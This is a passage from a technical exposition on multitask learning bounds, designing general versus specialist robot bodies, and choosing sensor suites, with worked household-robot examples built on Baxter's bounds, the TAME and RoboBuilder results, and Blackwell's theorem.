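| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1,010,000 |

The gain from learning tasks together depends on how much of the work they share. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019) shows that learning n tasks together can reduce the examples needed per task by a factor of between 1 and n. With a = 10 and b = 1,000, going from one task to a hundred reduces the examples per task by a factor of about 50, so the total number of examples slightly less than doubles. With a = 1,000 and b = 10, the examples per task fall only from 1,010 to 1,000.1, because nearly all the learning happens in the separate output layers.

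The table covers only the tasks on which the robot trained. For the shared features to be reliable on new tasks, the robot must have trained on enough different tasks, and Baxter's bound on that number grows in proportion to b. Here that means about 1,000 tasks, again ignoring constants. Training on them uses 11,000 examples, after which each new task needs ten examples instead of 1,010. Even if learning the training tasks had no value of its own, 11 new tasks would save as many examples as the training used.

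The constants in Baxter's general theorem are large, however. It requires at least 6,400 tasks, with at least 6,400 examples of each, to guarantee that the error on new tasks will be within ten percentage points of the training error. The bound is therefore more useful for seeing how the requirement changes with the number of tasks than for planning how much data to collect.

Experiments have needed far fewer tasks. Baxter reports one in which a network learned its features from 400 Japanese characters and then used them to classify about 2,600 characters it hadn't seen. Those features had several hundred thousand parameters, so the bound would have required hundreds of thousands of characters. He suspects the analysis could be tightened, and he couldn't prove that the number of tasks must grow in proportion to b.

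A smaller experiment in *Learning Model Bias* shows why the robot needs several tasks. The inputs were strings of ten bits containing between one and four ones, and the correct answer in every task depended only on the number of ones. A network trained on 131 examples of a single task learned it perfectly, but its features didn't separate strings with two, three and four ones, because the task didn't require that. Five tasks with 31 examples each used only slightly more examples in total, 155, and the features separated all four groups, though untidily. With 13 tasks, the features were perfect.

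Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, points out that somebody still has to guess the family of candidate biases, a guess he calls the *hyper-bias*. If no small set of features suits the environment, a learner that searches for such a set will find only bad ones. But he argues that a hyper-bias can be much weaker than a bias. For example, it is easier to assume that useful features of crockery exist than to say what they are.

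### What it takes to prove an advantage

The table doesn't prove that learning the tasks together takes fewer examples. Baxter's bound shows that 20 examples per task are enough when the robot learns a hundred tasks together and that 1,010 are enough when it learns them separately, but separate learning might need fewer than 1,010. If 15 per task were enough, learning the tasks together would have no advantage. Proving an advantage requires a lower bound on the number of examples that separate learning needs. Such a bound is hard to prove when the outputs are real numbers, because a single real number can carry an unlimited amount of information.

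Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, therefore counts information instead of examples. The environment's task distribution now serves as the true prior. The learner doesn't know this prior but has a set of candidates that includes it. When the learner identifies n tasks together, the average information it needs per task is approximately

a′ + b′ (log n) / n

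The term a′ is the entropy of the true prior, H(P) in the earlier calculation of the average saving, and experience with other tasks can't reduce it. The other term is the extra bits needed because the learner doesn't know the prior, where b′ is half the number of dimensions of the set of candidates. After n tasks, the learner can typically estimate each dimension to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log n bits per dimension. The total number of extra bits therefore grows only as log n, so the number per task goes to zero.

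Suppose a′ is eight bits and the candidates have 20 dimensions, so b′ is ten. Not knowing the prior then adds about 0.66 bits per task over 100 tasks, and about 0.1 over 1,000. The formula holds only for large n; at n = 1 it wrongly gives no extra bits. The earlier household, whose chores all fell in one of 4,096 blocks, needed fewer extra bits, at most 12 in total, because it had a finite list of candidates.

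This result can support a comparison because it is an approximate equality rather than an upper bound. A learner that already knows the true prior needs a′ per task however many tasks it learns together, so it gains nothing from learning them together. The entire advantage comes from sharing the work of finding the prior across tasks.

The formula assumes that the learner can ask yes/no questions about the task itself, as the household robot does. Baxter also analyzes a learner that sees only examples. After m examples of each task, its average loss in predicting the next one is about (a + b/n)/(2m) if it learns the n tasks together and (a + b)/(2m) if it learns them separately. With a = 10, b = 1,000 and n = 100 tasks, learning them together reduces the loss by a factor of about 50. These expressions are also exact in the limit of many examples, unlike the original bound.

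This result assumes that the true prior is among the candidates, and the formula for the information per task can fail for a small set of priors, which shrinks as n grows. For networks of simple on/off units, the 2000 paper later supplied the missing lower bound on the number of examples. With fewer than about k + W/n examples per task, up to constant and logarithmic factors, every learning method fails on some set of n tasks.

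### New tasks from the same environment

All of Baxter's guarantees for new tasks assume that old and new tasks are drawn independently from the same environment, a distribution over tasks. If a robot learns its prior in suburban kitchens and then works in a hospital, the theorems do not apply, however many kitchens it has seen.

The assumption can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. A hundred chores from one kitchen are not a hundred independent draws from the environment of all kitchens, so they are much weaker evidence about the next household than a hundred chores from different kitchens would be. Owners may also change what they ask for once they have a robot, starting with the chores they dislike most. The manufacturer should therefore count households as well as chores, and keep testing the prior on new requests.

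Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over new tasks, like the earlier bound on lost reward. If the best rule available under the learned bias has an average error of 2% across new tasks, the error could still be 20% or more on up to a tenth of them.

### Shared habits as a short description

A learned prior can also consist of habits. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The minimum description length principle favours the hypothesis that minimises the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known. Here the hypothesis is a *default policy*, a single rule for choosing actions across all the agent's tasks, and the data are the actions that solve those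 tasks.

For each new task, the agent trains a separate *control policy* to earn as much reward as possible, with a penalty for departing from the default. It then adds the control policy's choices to a record and retrains the default to imitate the whole record, with a complexity penalty that pushes unnecessary parameters towards zero. Without the complexity penalty, the default could memorise the first few tasks, but if the penalty is too heavy, the default misses what the tasks have in common.

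*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses the same arrangement and separates the description length of the default policy from the description length of a task's policy for someone who already has the default. The first corresponds to the bits needed for the design, and the second to the bits still needed to specify each task. The earlier example has the same form. Its shared 5,000-bit description cuts each chore from 500 bits to 200, so the total savings first exceed 5,000 bits on the 17th chore.

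Early in training, when the agent rarely earns reward, the control policy learns mostly by imitating the default. A good default can therefore help the agent reach its first rewards sooner.

How much the agent should carry over depends on how closely its tasks resemble each other. Moskovitz and colleagues model this with tasks that come in groups, as sports divide into ball games and endurance events. A number s between 0 and 1 compares the spread of solutions within a group with the spread over all groups. If the solution to one task has parameters w, the best estimate for the centre of its group is (1 − s)w. The agent therefore keeps almost everything it learned when s is close to 0 and nothing when s is 1. The agent doesn't know s, so the researchers choose a complexity penalty that favours small values. This penalty is again a hyper-bias, because it builds in the assumption that tasks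 cluster but not which tasks belong together.

They also prove that, as the number of tasks grows, the average loss of the learned default approaches that of the best fixed default chosen in hindsight. Like Baxter's result, this one assumes that tasks come independently from one distribution. A good default shortens the agent's training, but people still have to supply a reward function for every task, so the bits it saves may not be bits that an owner would have had to provide.

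### When nobody says how the tasks are related

Baxter's learner knows that its tasks share features, but not which ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, ask what happens when the learner doesn't know how useful each task is for the others. They consider yes/no classification with many source tasks and one target task. To make the problem easy, they assume that the same classifier is best for every task and that the tasks differ only in how much their data reveal about it.

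A *transfer exponent*, ρ, measures how useful a source is for the target task. A source with n examples and exponent ρ is worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 source examples are worth about 10,000 target examples if ρ is 1, but only about 100 if ρ is 2. Someone who knows the exponents can pool the most useful sources and ignore the rest. The gap between their error and the best classifier's then shrinks as useful sources are added, even if each one has only a few examples.

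A learner given only the data can't always do this. In the theorem, a noise parameter β equals one when labels are clear-cut and is lower when some are close to coin tosses. If β is below one, there are enough sources, and each has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, then every such learner has some collection of tasks on which it does no better, up to a constant factor, than it could with the target's own examples alone. On the same collection, a method that is also given the sources' ranking by usefulness can make the error arbitrarily small.

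A simplified example shows why. Suppose a robot must find out whether a piece of porcelain is dishwasher-safe, and the right answer is yes. It asks 810 households three times each. Ten know the answer and always say yes, while the other 800 toss a coin for each answer. About 100 of the coin-tossers will say yes all three times, and about 100 will say no all three times. With the ten informed households, that makes about 110 unanimous yeses against 100 unanimous nos. But chance typically shifts the difference by about 14, so "no" comes out ahead almost a quarter of the time. With 80,000 coin-tossers, it does so about 47% of the time. If the robot knew which ten households to trust, it would need only one answer from one of them.

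Asking each household more often seems to solve the problem. With 20 answers each, only about one coin-tosser in 524,000 gives the same answer every time, so the informed households stand out. The 2020 theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only tasks with at most two examples each when β = ½, and at most 18 when β = 0.1.

*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) removes that limit. Its construction makes the useful sources noisy too, so unanimity no longer identifies them. For any number of examples per task, n, there are collections of tasks on which no method given only the data can match one that is told which sources are useful. At β = ½ with ten examples per task, being told this helps at least as much as having about 46 times as much data, ignoring constants.

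This is a real extension, but a less discouraging one than the paper's title suggests. The theorem requires at least n^(nβ/(1 − β)) tasks, where n is the number of examples per task. At β = ½, that is 3,125 tasks for five examples each and ten billion for ten. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a manufacturer with 1,000 tasks once it has five examples of each, so for a fixed number of tasks, more examples per task may still help. The failure is also milder than in the 2020 theorem, because in the new construction a learner that pools all the data keeps improving as tasks accumulate, though more slowly than an informed one.

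Neither result contradicts Baxter. His bound requires at least a examples per task, however many tasks there are, and it concerns the average over tasks. Hanneke and Kpotufe hold the number of examples per task fixed and ask whether more tasks alone can reduce the error on one particular target. They leave aside the case where tasks share a hidden set of features. A designer who has good reason to believe in shared features has already supplied some of the knowledge that Hanneke and Kpotufe's learner lacks.

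A learner can also adapt without being told everything in several situations. If labels are clear-cut (β = 1), pooling all the data is nearly optimal. A learner with only one source can always adapt, and so can one for which some fixed fraction of the sources, such as half, is close to the target. Hanneke and Xu add that pooling is nearly optimal when there are very few tasks relative to the number of examples per task. Nobody yet knows what is possible between that case and the enormous numbers of tasks in the impossibility results. Pooling isn't always the best choice for an uninformed learner. When one clearly informative source is hidden among many whose labels are coin tosses, the error from pooling can stay large indefinitely, while a method that looks for a classifier compatible with every source separately has an error of order 1/n.

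The most useful exception for a designer is a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe's ranking method needs no other information about how the tasks are related, and an approximate ranking is often enough. Mistakes do little harm unless they move a source across the point where adding more sources stops helping. Ranking a hundred sources takes at most 525 bits, which is small compared with the bits needed for the designs in the first table. But the ranking applies to only one target. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the best pool of data can differ between two tasks even when the same classifier is best for both. If the manufacturer can give a general rule for which chores resemble which, it only has to specify that rule once. Otherwise every new chore needs a new ranking, and those bits count as per-task specification again.

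## Choosing how general a robot's body should be

The manufacturer can also build assumptions into the robot's body, as with the soft fingers and capped grip, which work whatever reward function the robot learns from. Some are hard priors. For example, a robot whose arm is too short can't learn to reach the top shelf under any reward function. Other features only make some behaviours easier. A leg with the right length and weight swings forward almost by itself, so walking takes less control than hopping, though the robot can still hop.

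### How physical constraints shrink the controller

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, calculate how much simpler a controller can be when the body rules out some behaviours. They describe a robot as a loop. Its sensors turn the state of the world, which includes the robot's own body, into a reading. A *policy* gives the probability of each motor command for each reading, and physics turns the command into a new state. If w is the current state, s a reading, a a command and w′ the next state, then

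P(w′ | w) = Σₛ Σₐ β(s | w) π(a | s) α(w′ | w, a)

Here β describes the sensors, π the policy, and α the physics of the body and its surroundings. The manufacturer fixes β and the body's part of α when it builds the robot, so learning can change only π. A *behaviour* is the full set of probabilities P(w′ | w). Two policies that produce the same probabilities count as one behaviour, even if they send different commands.

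The central quantity is the *embodied behaviour dimension*, d, the number of independent values needed to specify one behaviour among all those the body can produce. Suppose a gripper has four possible sensor readings and four commands, from weak to strong. For each reading, a policy gives every command a probability. The four probabilities sum to one, so three values specify them, which makes 12 values across the four readings. If every command has a different effect, d is also 12. If the manufacturer caps the force so that the three strongest commands produce the same grip, only the probability of the weakest command matters, and d falls to four. At four bits per value, specifying a behaviour then takes 16 bits instead of 48, but the robot can no longer grip hard enough to open a stuck jar.

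Real bodies impose many constraints of this kind. A train can't reverse instantly, and a robot's knee can move only to a neighbouring angle in one time step, whatever the controller commands. In the extreme case, the Passive Dynamic Walker, a pair of mechanical legs from 1990, walks down a slope with no controller.

A small d allows a small controller. Montúfar and colleagues prove that a robot can produce any of its behaviours with a policy that has at most |S| + d non-zero probabilities, where |S| is the number of sensor readings that matter. The gripper with the capped force therefore needs at most eight of its 16 probabilities. The proof treats the set of all possible policies as a many-sided solid, which the loop above projects onto a d-dimensional shape. The solid's d-dimensional faces are enough to cover that whole shape, and the policies on those faces have few non-zero probabilities.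 It follows that a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, needs at most |S| + d − 1 hidden units.

The researchers tested this formula on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. With 16 levels per joint, there are 16¹², or about 280 trillion, possible readings and as many possible commands. A network that could represent every policy would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units, according to their lower bound. During the robot's normal walk, only 63 readings remained after the researchers dropped the rarest fifth of the data, and they estimated d at three. The formula then gives 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units. They trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units. With close to 65 units, the best networks approached the target distance of 20.6 metres in 30 seconds.

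The drop from 8 × 10²⁶ units to 65 depends on the task as well as the body, because the researchers asked for only one way of walking. If every reading could occur, |S| would be 16¹² and the same formula would give at least 280 trillion units. They also estimated d from recordings of that one walk, so d doesn't describe everything the body can do. A robot with more tasks encounters more readings, so the formula gives a larger controller even if the body stays the same.

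### Learning to use the body

A robot still has to learn how to use a well-designed body. *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (Langer and Ay, 2022) gives the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. Walking and drawing are easier when done slowly, so the child expects cycling to be too, but a bicycle is more stable at speed. The child has to correct this prediction before the bicycle can help with balancing.

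Langer and Ay tested the idea on simulated agents that had to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each agent had two wall sensors and a controller made of two on/off units. Agents given accurate predictions of their actions' effects hardly used the controller. Agents that had to learn to make these predictions combined a lot of information in the controller at first, and less once they succeeded. The less successful agents kept combining a lot. When Langer and Ay removed the connections between the two units, hardly any agents learned, and the few that did combined the information in the part that predicts the next sensor reading.

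These agents are extremely simple, and a fall in complexity after success doesn't prove that complexity caused the success. Removing the connections gave better evidence because it changed the controller directly. The result is compatible with cheap control, which concerns how large a controller must be to represent a behaviour, not how large it must be to learn one. Montúfar and colleagues set training aside and reported the best of 1,000 runs for each controller size.

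If a manufacturer knows a robot's chores in advance, it can train a large controller in the factory and sell the robot with a small one. A robot that has to learn new chores in its owner's home needs a controller with spare capacity, however well its body suits those chores.

### Selecting a body without any reward

The manufacturer won't know every chore in advance, so it needs a way to judge bodies without a list of tasks. Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution*, propose choosing bodies that can reach many different states and whose actions reliably determine which state they reach. They measure this with the mutual information between the action A and the final state S:

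I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is large when the body reaches many states, and H(S | A) is small when the action determines the outcome. For example, a body with four equally likely actions scores two bits if each action leads to a different state. It scores zero if all four lead to the same state, or if each leads to one of the same four states at random, because in both cases the robot has no control over where it ends up.

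Their method, TAME, drives each joint with a randomly chosen pattern, such as a rhythmic swing or a constant push. A neural network then predicts from the final state which patterns the joints used. More accurate predictions give the body a higher score, with an adjustment for the number of joints. TAME mutates the best bodies by changing, adding or removing limbs, and repeats the process for 60 generations of 24 bodies. The researchers train controllers for actual tasks only after TAME has selected a body.

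The experiments compared TAME with two versions of Neural Graph Evolution (NGE), a method that uses task rewards to select bodies. Every method had the same number of simulated steps. The table gives average scores over the tasks in each environment. Higher scores are better.

| Environment and tasks | TAME, no rewards | NGE, task rewards (two versions) | Random bodies | Human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
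| Two dimensions: run forwards, run backwards, jump | 700.4 | 649.2 and 640.8 | 329.6 | 846.9 |
| Same tasks, adjusting a cheetah-like body | 1,000.0 | 1,012.8 and 1,034.3 | 974.6 | 846.9 |
| Three dimensions: move in four directions | 533.5 | 475.7 and 538.3 | 302.3 | none |
| Arm: reach random points | −0.1 | −117.5 and −131.5 | −40.7 | 89.1 |
| Arm: push two boxes in three directions | −295.5 | −364.0 and −344.3 | −449.1 | −388.8 |

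TAME used no task rewards, but it did about as well as NGE or better. It was also faster. In two dimensions, it took 2.3 hours on two processor cores, while the first version of NGE took 3.9 hours on eight.

Knowing the tasks may still help a designer choose a body. On the reaching task, the bodies that NGE selected did worse than random ones, so NGE evidently failed to use the rewards. It has to train a controller to judge each body, and the shared budget left only a handful of attempts per task. The comparison therefore shows that when there is too little compute to measure task scores properly, a general score that needs less of it can select better bodies. The human designs still did better than TAME at reaching and at the first set of running and jumping tasks.

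Both parts of the score matter, at least for movement. When Hejna and colleagues rewarded only the variety of final states, the movement result fell to 360 in two dimensions and 226 in three, while the result for pushing boxes stayed about the same.

TAME needs no reward function, but it still depends on how the designer defines a state and which action patterns the designer chooses. In the pushing environment, the state consists only of the two boxes' positions, which comes close to specifying the task. When the researchers gave the arms the walkers' rhythmic action patterns, the pushing score fell to −431.7, little better than for random bodies. Because every short episode starts from the same state, TAME is also unlikely to favour abilities that a body could use only far from that state.

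### What one body for everything costs

Two experiments from 2026 compare a single body with bodies made for individual tasks. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved robot hands with up to five appendages and 25 joints, without assuming a palm or fingers. They evolved specialist hands for single tasks and one generalist hand for five. The generalist had a separately trained controller for each task, so the tasks shared only its body.

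| Task | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a cube repeatedly | 7.75 full turns in a minute | More turns than the specialist |
| Hang from a bar | Held on for the full test in 99.9% of episodes | Nearly as long |
| Pick up an object and hold it against a pull | Held for nearly the whole test | Held for a quarter of the test |
| Hold a swinging hammer | Dropped it in 1 episode in 30 | Dropped it in 1 episode in 5 |
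| Rotate an object | Full rate | A quarter of the specialist's rate |

The generalist therefore performed almost as well as the specialists on two tasks and much worse on the other three. The gaps were largest for rotating objects and holding the hammer, the tasks whose specialists had the most appendages. The hammer specialist had five, while the generalist relied on two.

Some of the gap may come from the search rather than from physics. The generalist flips better than the flipping specialist, and the search for that specialist could have chosen the generalist's body, so it didn't find the best body for flipping. The search for a generalist was a single trial of 70 generations. From about generation 11 to generation 55, its leading body could neither pick up objects nor hold the hammer. The body from generation 56 could do both, and it differed only in having one fewer segment on its long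 appendage and one more on its short one. A longer search might have found a better generalist.

Greater breadth within a single task did not always reduce performance. Guo and colleagues built two of their object-rotating robots and tested them on 15 new objects. The robot with two working appendages rotated all 15, while the one with four rotated only the five cubes and an orange, and was no faster than the first on the cubes.

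In the second experiment, *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) asked AI coding agents to design small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts. The robots had to cross ten obstacles. At the easiest level, each of the four agents solved nine or ten obstacles when it could design a new robot for each. When an agent had to design one robot for all ten, that robot crossed three to six in simulation, even with a different program for each obstacle.

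Dividing the work helped somewhat. The single robot designed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the four agents, crossed six obstacles in simulation and five on the real course. Nehme and colleagues then used ten copies of Astra as specialists, one per obstacle, and an eleventh to combine their designs. The specialists' separate robots crossed nine obstacles, and the combined robot crossed seven. Each method ran only once, and they treat a difference of one obstacle as noise, so seven is not clearly better than six. The gap between separate robots and a single robot is more reliable, because it appeared for all four agents.

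The obstacles required conflicting body designs. Crossing bumps takes ground clearance, but a narrow bridge requires wheels close together, and a tall, narrow robot tips over easily. Climbing a wall takes reach, which usually adds weight, while travelling along a rope requires a light chassis that hangs from above. The combined robot failed on the rope for this reason. It also failed to make a U-turn on a tilted plate, although a specialist robot had done so. Nehme and colleagues name no physical conflict for the U-turn, so a better designer might have kept that ability.

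Sometimes two tasks need the same body part to be different sizes. *Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary Specialists* (Sinha, Sontakke and colleagues, 2026) optimised a light two-legged robot partly held up by helium balloons. The best body for getting over obstacles had upper and lower leg segments of 458 mm each, while the best body for climbing ramps had segments of 300 and 280 mm. The original robot, with 450 mm segments, couldn't climb the ramp at a slope of 80%. A leg of fixed length has to favour one task or compromise on both, and a better controller can't remove that conflict.

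### Ways to choose a generalist

If no body is best at everything, the manufacturer needs a rule for comparing bodies that are good at different things. The most common rule is average performance over a sample of tasks. Schneider, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024) used it in *Task-Driven Co-Design of Mobile Manipulators* to decide where and at what angle to attach an arm to a wheeled base. They trained a controller for each candidate, scored it by its average success on household tasks such as opening drawers, and tested the best designs on tasks they had held back. On both sets of tasks, these designs clearly outperformed the usual mounting, which copies the way arms sit on a tabletop.

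They also tried a general index of how freely the hand can move in every direction, averaged over the space around the robot, which takes much less computation and needs no tasks. Designs chosen with this index also improved on the tabletop mounting, but scoring by task success gave the best designs. TAME's advantage over task rewards therefore doesn't apply to a designer who has representative tasks and can train a good controller for each candidate.

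Which body has the highest average depends on how the designer scales the scores. Guo and colleagues first divided each task's score by the best specialist's score and added up the results. The body with the highest total dropped the hammer in almost every episode. They then divided instead by the best score that any body in the generalist trial had reached on each task, and the body from generation 56, the generalist in the table above, came first.

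Judging each body by its worst task would also have ruled out the one that kept dropping the hammer. But a single impossible task can prevent this rule from distinguishing between bodies. In RoboBuilder, every combined robot failed at least one obstacle, so all of them would tie at zero.

*MOCHA* (Madabushi, Janwani and Tucker, 2026) proposes a third rule, for cases where one body has to serve several goals whose relative importance is not yet known. Different controllers give the same body different combinations of scores on these goals, such as fast but wasteful or slow but efficient. MOCHA plots these combinations and measures the *hypervolume*, the volume of all score combinations that the body can match or exceed. The generalist is the body with the largest hypervolume.

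Suppose the goals are speed and gentleness. Body A scores 10 for speed and 1 for gentleness with one controller, and 1 and 10 with another. Body B always scores 5 for both. The hypervolume, here an area, is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 for A and 25 for B, so it favors B. B is the right choice for an owner who wants every glass carried both quickly and gently, but an owner who wants speed for some chores and gentleness for others is better off with A. With the right controller, A also scores higher than B under any weighted sum of the two scores. With equal weights, for example, A gets 5.5 and B gets 5.

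Hypervolume also depends on where each scale's zero is set. If the designer adds ten points to every gentleness score, A's area becomes 119 and B's becomes 75, so the ranking reverses even though neither robot has changed. A designer who uses this rule has to choose a meaningful zero for every goal.

Madabushi and colleagues applied this method to a simulated cheetah with six adjustable leg segments and three goals: running fast, raising its hips high and saving energy. The generalist looked and performed much like the specialist for height, rather than balancing the three goals evenly. The specialist for running was far better at both running and saving energy, so it would be a better choice for a buyer who cares mainly about speed. The method uses one shared network to score all bodies, so some scores may be inaccurate, and nobody has yet built the resulting designs.

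For a household robot, the most sensible rule is usually an average weighted by how often each chore comes up and how much it matters, with a minimum standard for chores the robot must never fail. Hypervolume is more useful when the manufacturer can't yet estimate those weights.

### Reusing the design tool instead of the body

The manufacturer can also avoid choosing one general body by making new ones easy to design. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) first trains a controller and a *value function*, which predicts how much reward the controller will earn with a given body, on random variations of up to 50 legged robots. To improve a body, the method calculates how a small change in each length, mass or motor limit would affect the prediction, adjusts them all slightly to raise it, and repeats. A single design can have more than 1,100 adjustable numbers.

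Training takes seven to nine hours, and each new design then takes one or two minutes, so a hundred designs would take about 9 to 12 hours in all. The other methods in the comparison need a new training run for every design, and they produced bodies that were about as good or slightly worse. Because each design takes so little time, the tool can reach its break-even number quickly.

The prediction is reliable only for bodies similar to those in the training data. When the researchers left the search unconstrained, it often found bodies with high predicted rewards that performed terribly, so they subtract a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a known reference design. The method also can't add or remove limbs, and the researchers tested its designs only in simulation.

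A design tool also involves a trade-off between breadth and strength. Training on all 50 robots gave better results for a four-legged robot and a humanoid than training only on variations of each. But for a six-legged robot, a tool trained only on six-legged robots did better. The full set contained only four six-legged robots, compared with 15 four-legged robots and 31 bipeds and humanoids. The tool covers many bodies but only one task, following commands to walk in a given direction at a given speed. A manufacturer that wants hands for different chores would have to train it on those chores as well.

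Sinha and colleagues found a related problem with their balloon-assisted robot. A single controller for all bodies tended to move them in similar ways, so a body that needed a different gait could seem worse than it was. They instead trained several controllers, each for one region of possible designs. The resulting bodies could cross obstacles 5 to 9 cm higher and climb ramps 10 to 12.7 percentage points steeper than those found with other shared controllers. For 200 candidate bodies, the method took 67.4% less time than training a new controller for each one. If nearly all of its time went into the initial training, it saved time only beyond about 65 candidates.

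Robots that are easy to design can still be hard to build. The typical successful RoboBuilder robot had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to assemble by hand, and only 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. No household will build a new robot for every chore. A manufacturer could more realistically design one base and arm for general use and a few interchangeable hands for chores with conflicting requirements. The owner would then have to choose a hand for each chore, but specifying one of four hands takes only two bits of information.

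## Choosing a sensor suite for many tasks

A robot arm can use only one interchangeable hand at a time, but a robot can carry a camera, a microphone and a touch sensor at once. A sensor that helps on some tasks therefore doesn't have to hurt on others, and for an ideal reasoner whose sensors use no resources, it never does. The trade-off returns when sensors use resources, or when the robot has to learn from limited data what their readings mean.

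### Blackwell's theorem

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, restate the result. A *decision problem* consists of a prior over states of the world, a list of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. A sensor gives readings with probabilities that depend on the state. By Blackwell's theorem, one sensor is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first sensor's readings can reproduce the second's. In symbols, if the first sensor gives reading y in state x with probability κ(y | x), and the second gives reading z with probability μ(z | x), there must be fixed probabilities λ with

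μ(z | x) = Σ_y κ(y | x) λ(z | y)

One half of the theorem is easy, because an agent with the first sensor can add the noise to its own readings and then do whatever an agent with the second sensor would do. More surprisingly, if no added noise can turn the first sensor's readings into the second's, the second sensor does better on some decision problem.

Suppose a cup may be dirty or clean, and cracked or intact, with all four combinations equally likely. A camera detects only dirt, and a microphone detects only cracks. The robot taps the cup, and the microphone picks up the ring. The table gives the best possible chance of a correct decision.

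| Decision | No sensor | Camera | Microphone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cup dirty? | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Is the cup cracked? | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Is it both clean and sound? | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Neither sensor dominates the other, because adding noise to information about dirt cannot produce information about cracks. The pair dominates each sensor, because ignoring one of two readings is a way of adding noise. In the last row, each sensor is useless alone but the pair is perfect, so testing sensors one at a time can miss their value as a pair.

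An ideal reasoner is never worse off with an additional sensor that requires no extra resources, because adding a microphone, for example, doesn't remove any of the information from a camera. A prior, by contrast, can favour some specifications only by disfavouring others.

However, more information doesn't always help. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes a sensor that identifies one of two states correctly 75% of the time. Two independent readings dominate one, but if the robot only has to guess the state, and both states are equally likely, a second reading leaves its accuracy at 75%. When the readings disagree, it can do no better than chance. The second reading becomes useful if the robot can also ask its owner. If a correct guess earns 1, a wrong one 0 and asking 0.6, the expected reward rises from 0.75 to about 0.79, because the robot can guess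 when the readings agree and ask when they don't.

A sensor can be worth adding even when the suite already has a better one of the same kind. Liang compares two measurements whose errors have variances of 1 and 2. The first dominates the second, but if their errors are independent, combining them reduces the error variance to 2/3. If the second measurement is just the first with more noise, it adds nothing.

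Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of sensors unranked. Bertschinger and Rauh also show that, with more than two possible states, there may be no least informative sensor among those at least as good as two given ones. A designer who wants to replace the two with the simplest such sensor may therefore find several candidates and no best one.

In *Prior-Free Blackwell*, Rosenthal (2025) ranks more pairs of sensors by considering a decision-maker who has no prior, sees how often each reading occurs across a whole population, and judges each action by its worst case. Suppose cups can be sound, chipped or cracked. Sensor A always recognises a sound cup but can't tell chipped from cracked. Sensor B gives reading 1 or 2 at random for a sound cup, 2 or 3 at random for a chipped one, and always 3 for a cracked one. Neither sensor dominates for a robot holding one cup, but B is at least as good in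 every problem where a manufacturer must choose one setting for every kitchen. This is because the manufacturer can work out how common each kind of cup is from the frequencies of B's readings.

### When sensors cost something

Real sensors cost money, add weight, and use power and computation on every chore. Suppose a touch sensor raises the reward on fragile chores by 0.10, but its weight lowers the reward on all chores by 0.02. The sensor is worth fitting if more than a fifth of the chores are fragile. In this example, the sensor does help on the tasks it suits and hurt on the others, but the harm comes from its weight rather than the information it provides.

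*CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing a vehicle's sensors together with its body, software and computer. A simulation records every place that the motion planner must check for obstacles. A sensor and its detection software cover a place if they miss few enough objects and raise few enough false alarms there. An optimiser then finds the cheapest combination of sensors, software and mounting positions that covers every recorded place.

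In a case study on urban driving, the method selected cameras when the priority was low price or weight, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, when the priority was low energy use or computation. Harder driving tasks required more resources. A suite for several tasks must meet the needs of all of them. If everything fits on the robot, the shared suite costs at least as much as the cheapest suite for the most demanding task, and at most as much as separate suites for all the tasks combined. Its cost is closer to the minimum when the tasks need the same information.

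### How much reward a sensor allows

To judge whether a sensor is worth its cost, a designer needs to know how much it could contribute. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive an upper limit that holds for every possible controller, however large or well trained. Put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Let R₀ be the best expected reward without any sensor, and I the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the state, in bits. For a single decision, the expected reward can't exceed the largest p for which

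p log₂(p/R₀) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − R₀)) ≤ I

The left side is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability R₀. If the readings were independent of the state, no controller could earn more than R₀. The mutual information measures how far the real sensor is from independence, and the controller can't increase that distance by processing the readings.

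For the sensor that is right 75% of the time, R₀ is 0.5 and I is about 0.19 bits, which gives a limit of exactly 0.75. The robot reaches this limit by acting on the sensor's reading. A second reading raises I to 0.33 bits and the limit to 0.83, but the robot can still achieve only 0.75.

Majumdar and colleagues call their limit the "task-relevant information potential", but the information term I includes all information about the state, even what is irrelevant to the task. In the cup example, the camera supplies one bit, so the formula allows a perfect score at detecting cracks, although the actual chance of success is 50%. The designer can fix this by defining the state as narrowly as the task permits. If the state includes only whether the cup is cracked, the camera supplies zero bits and the limit is 0.5.

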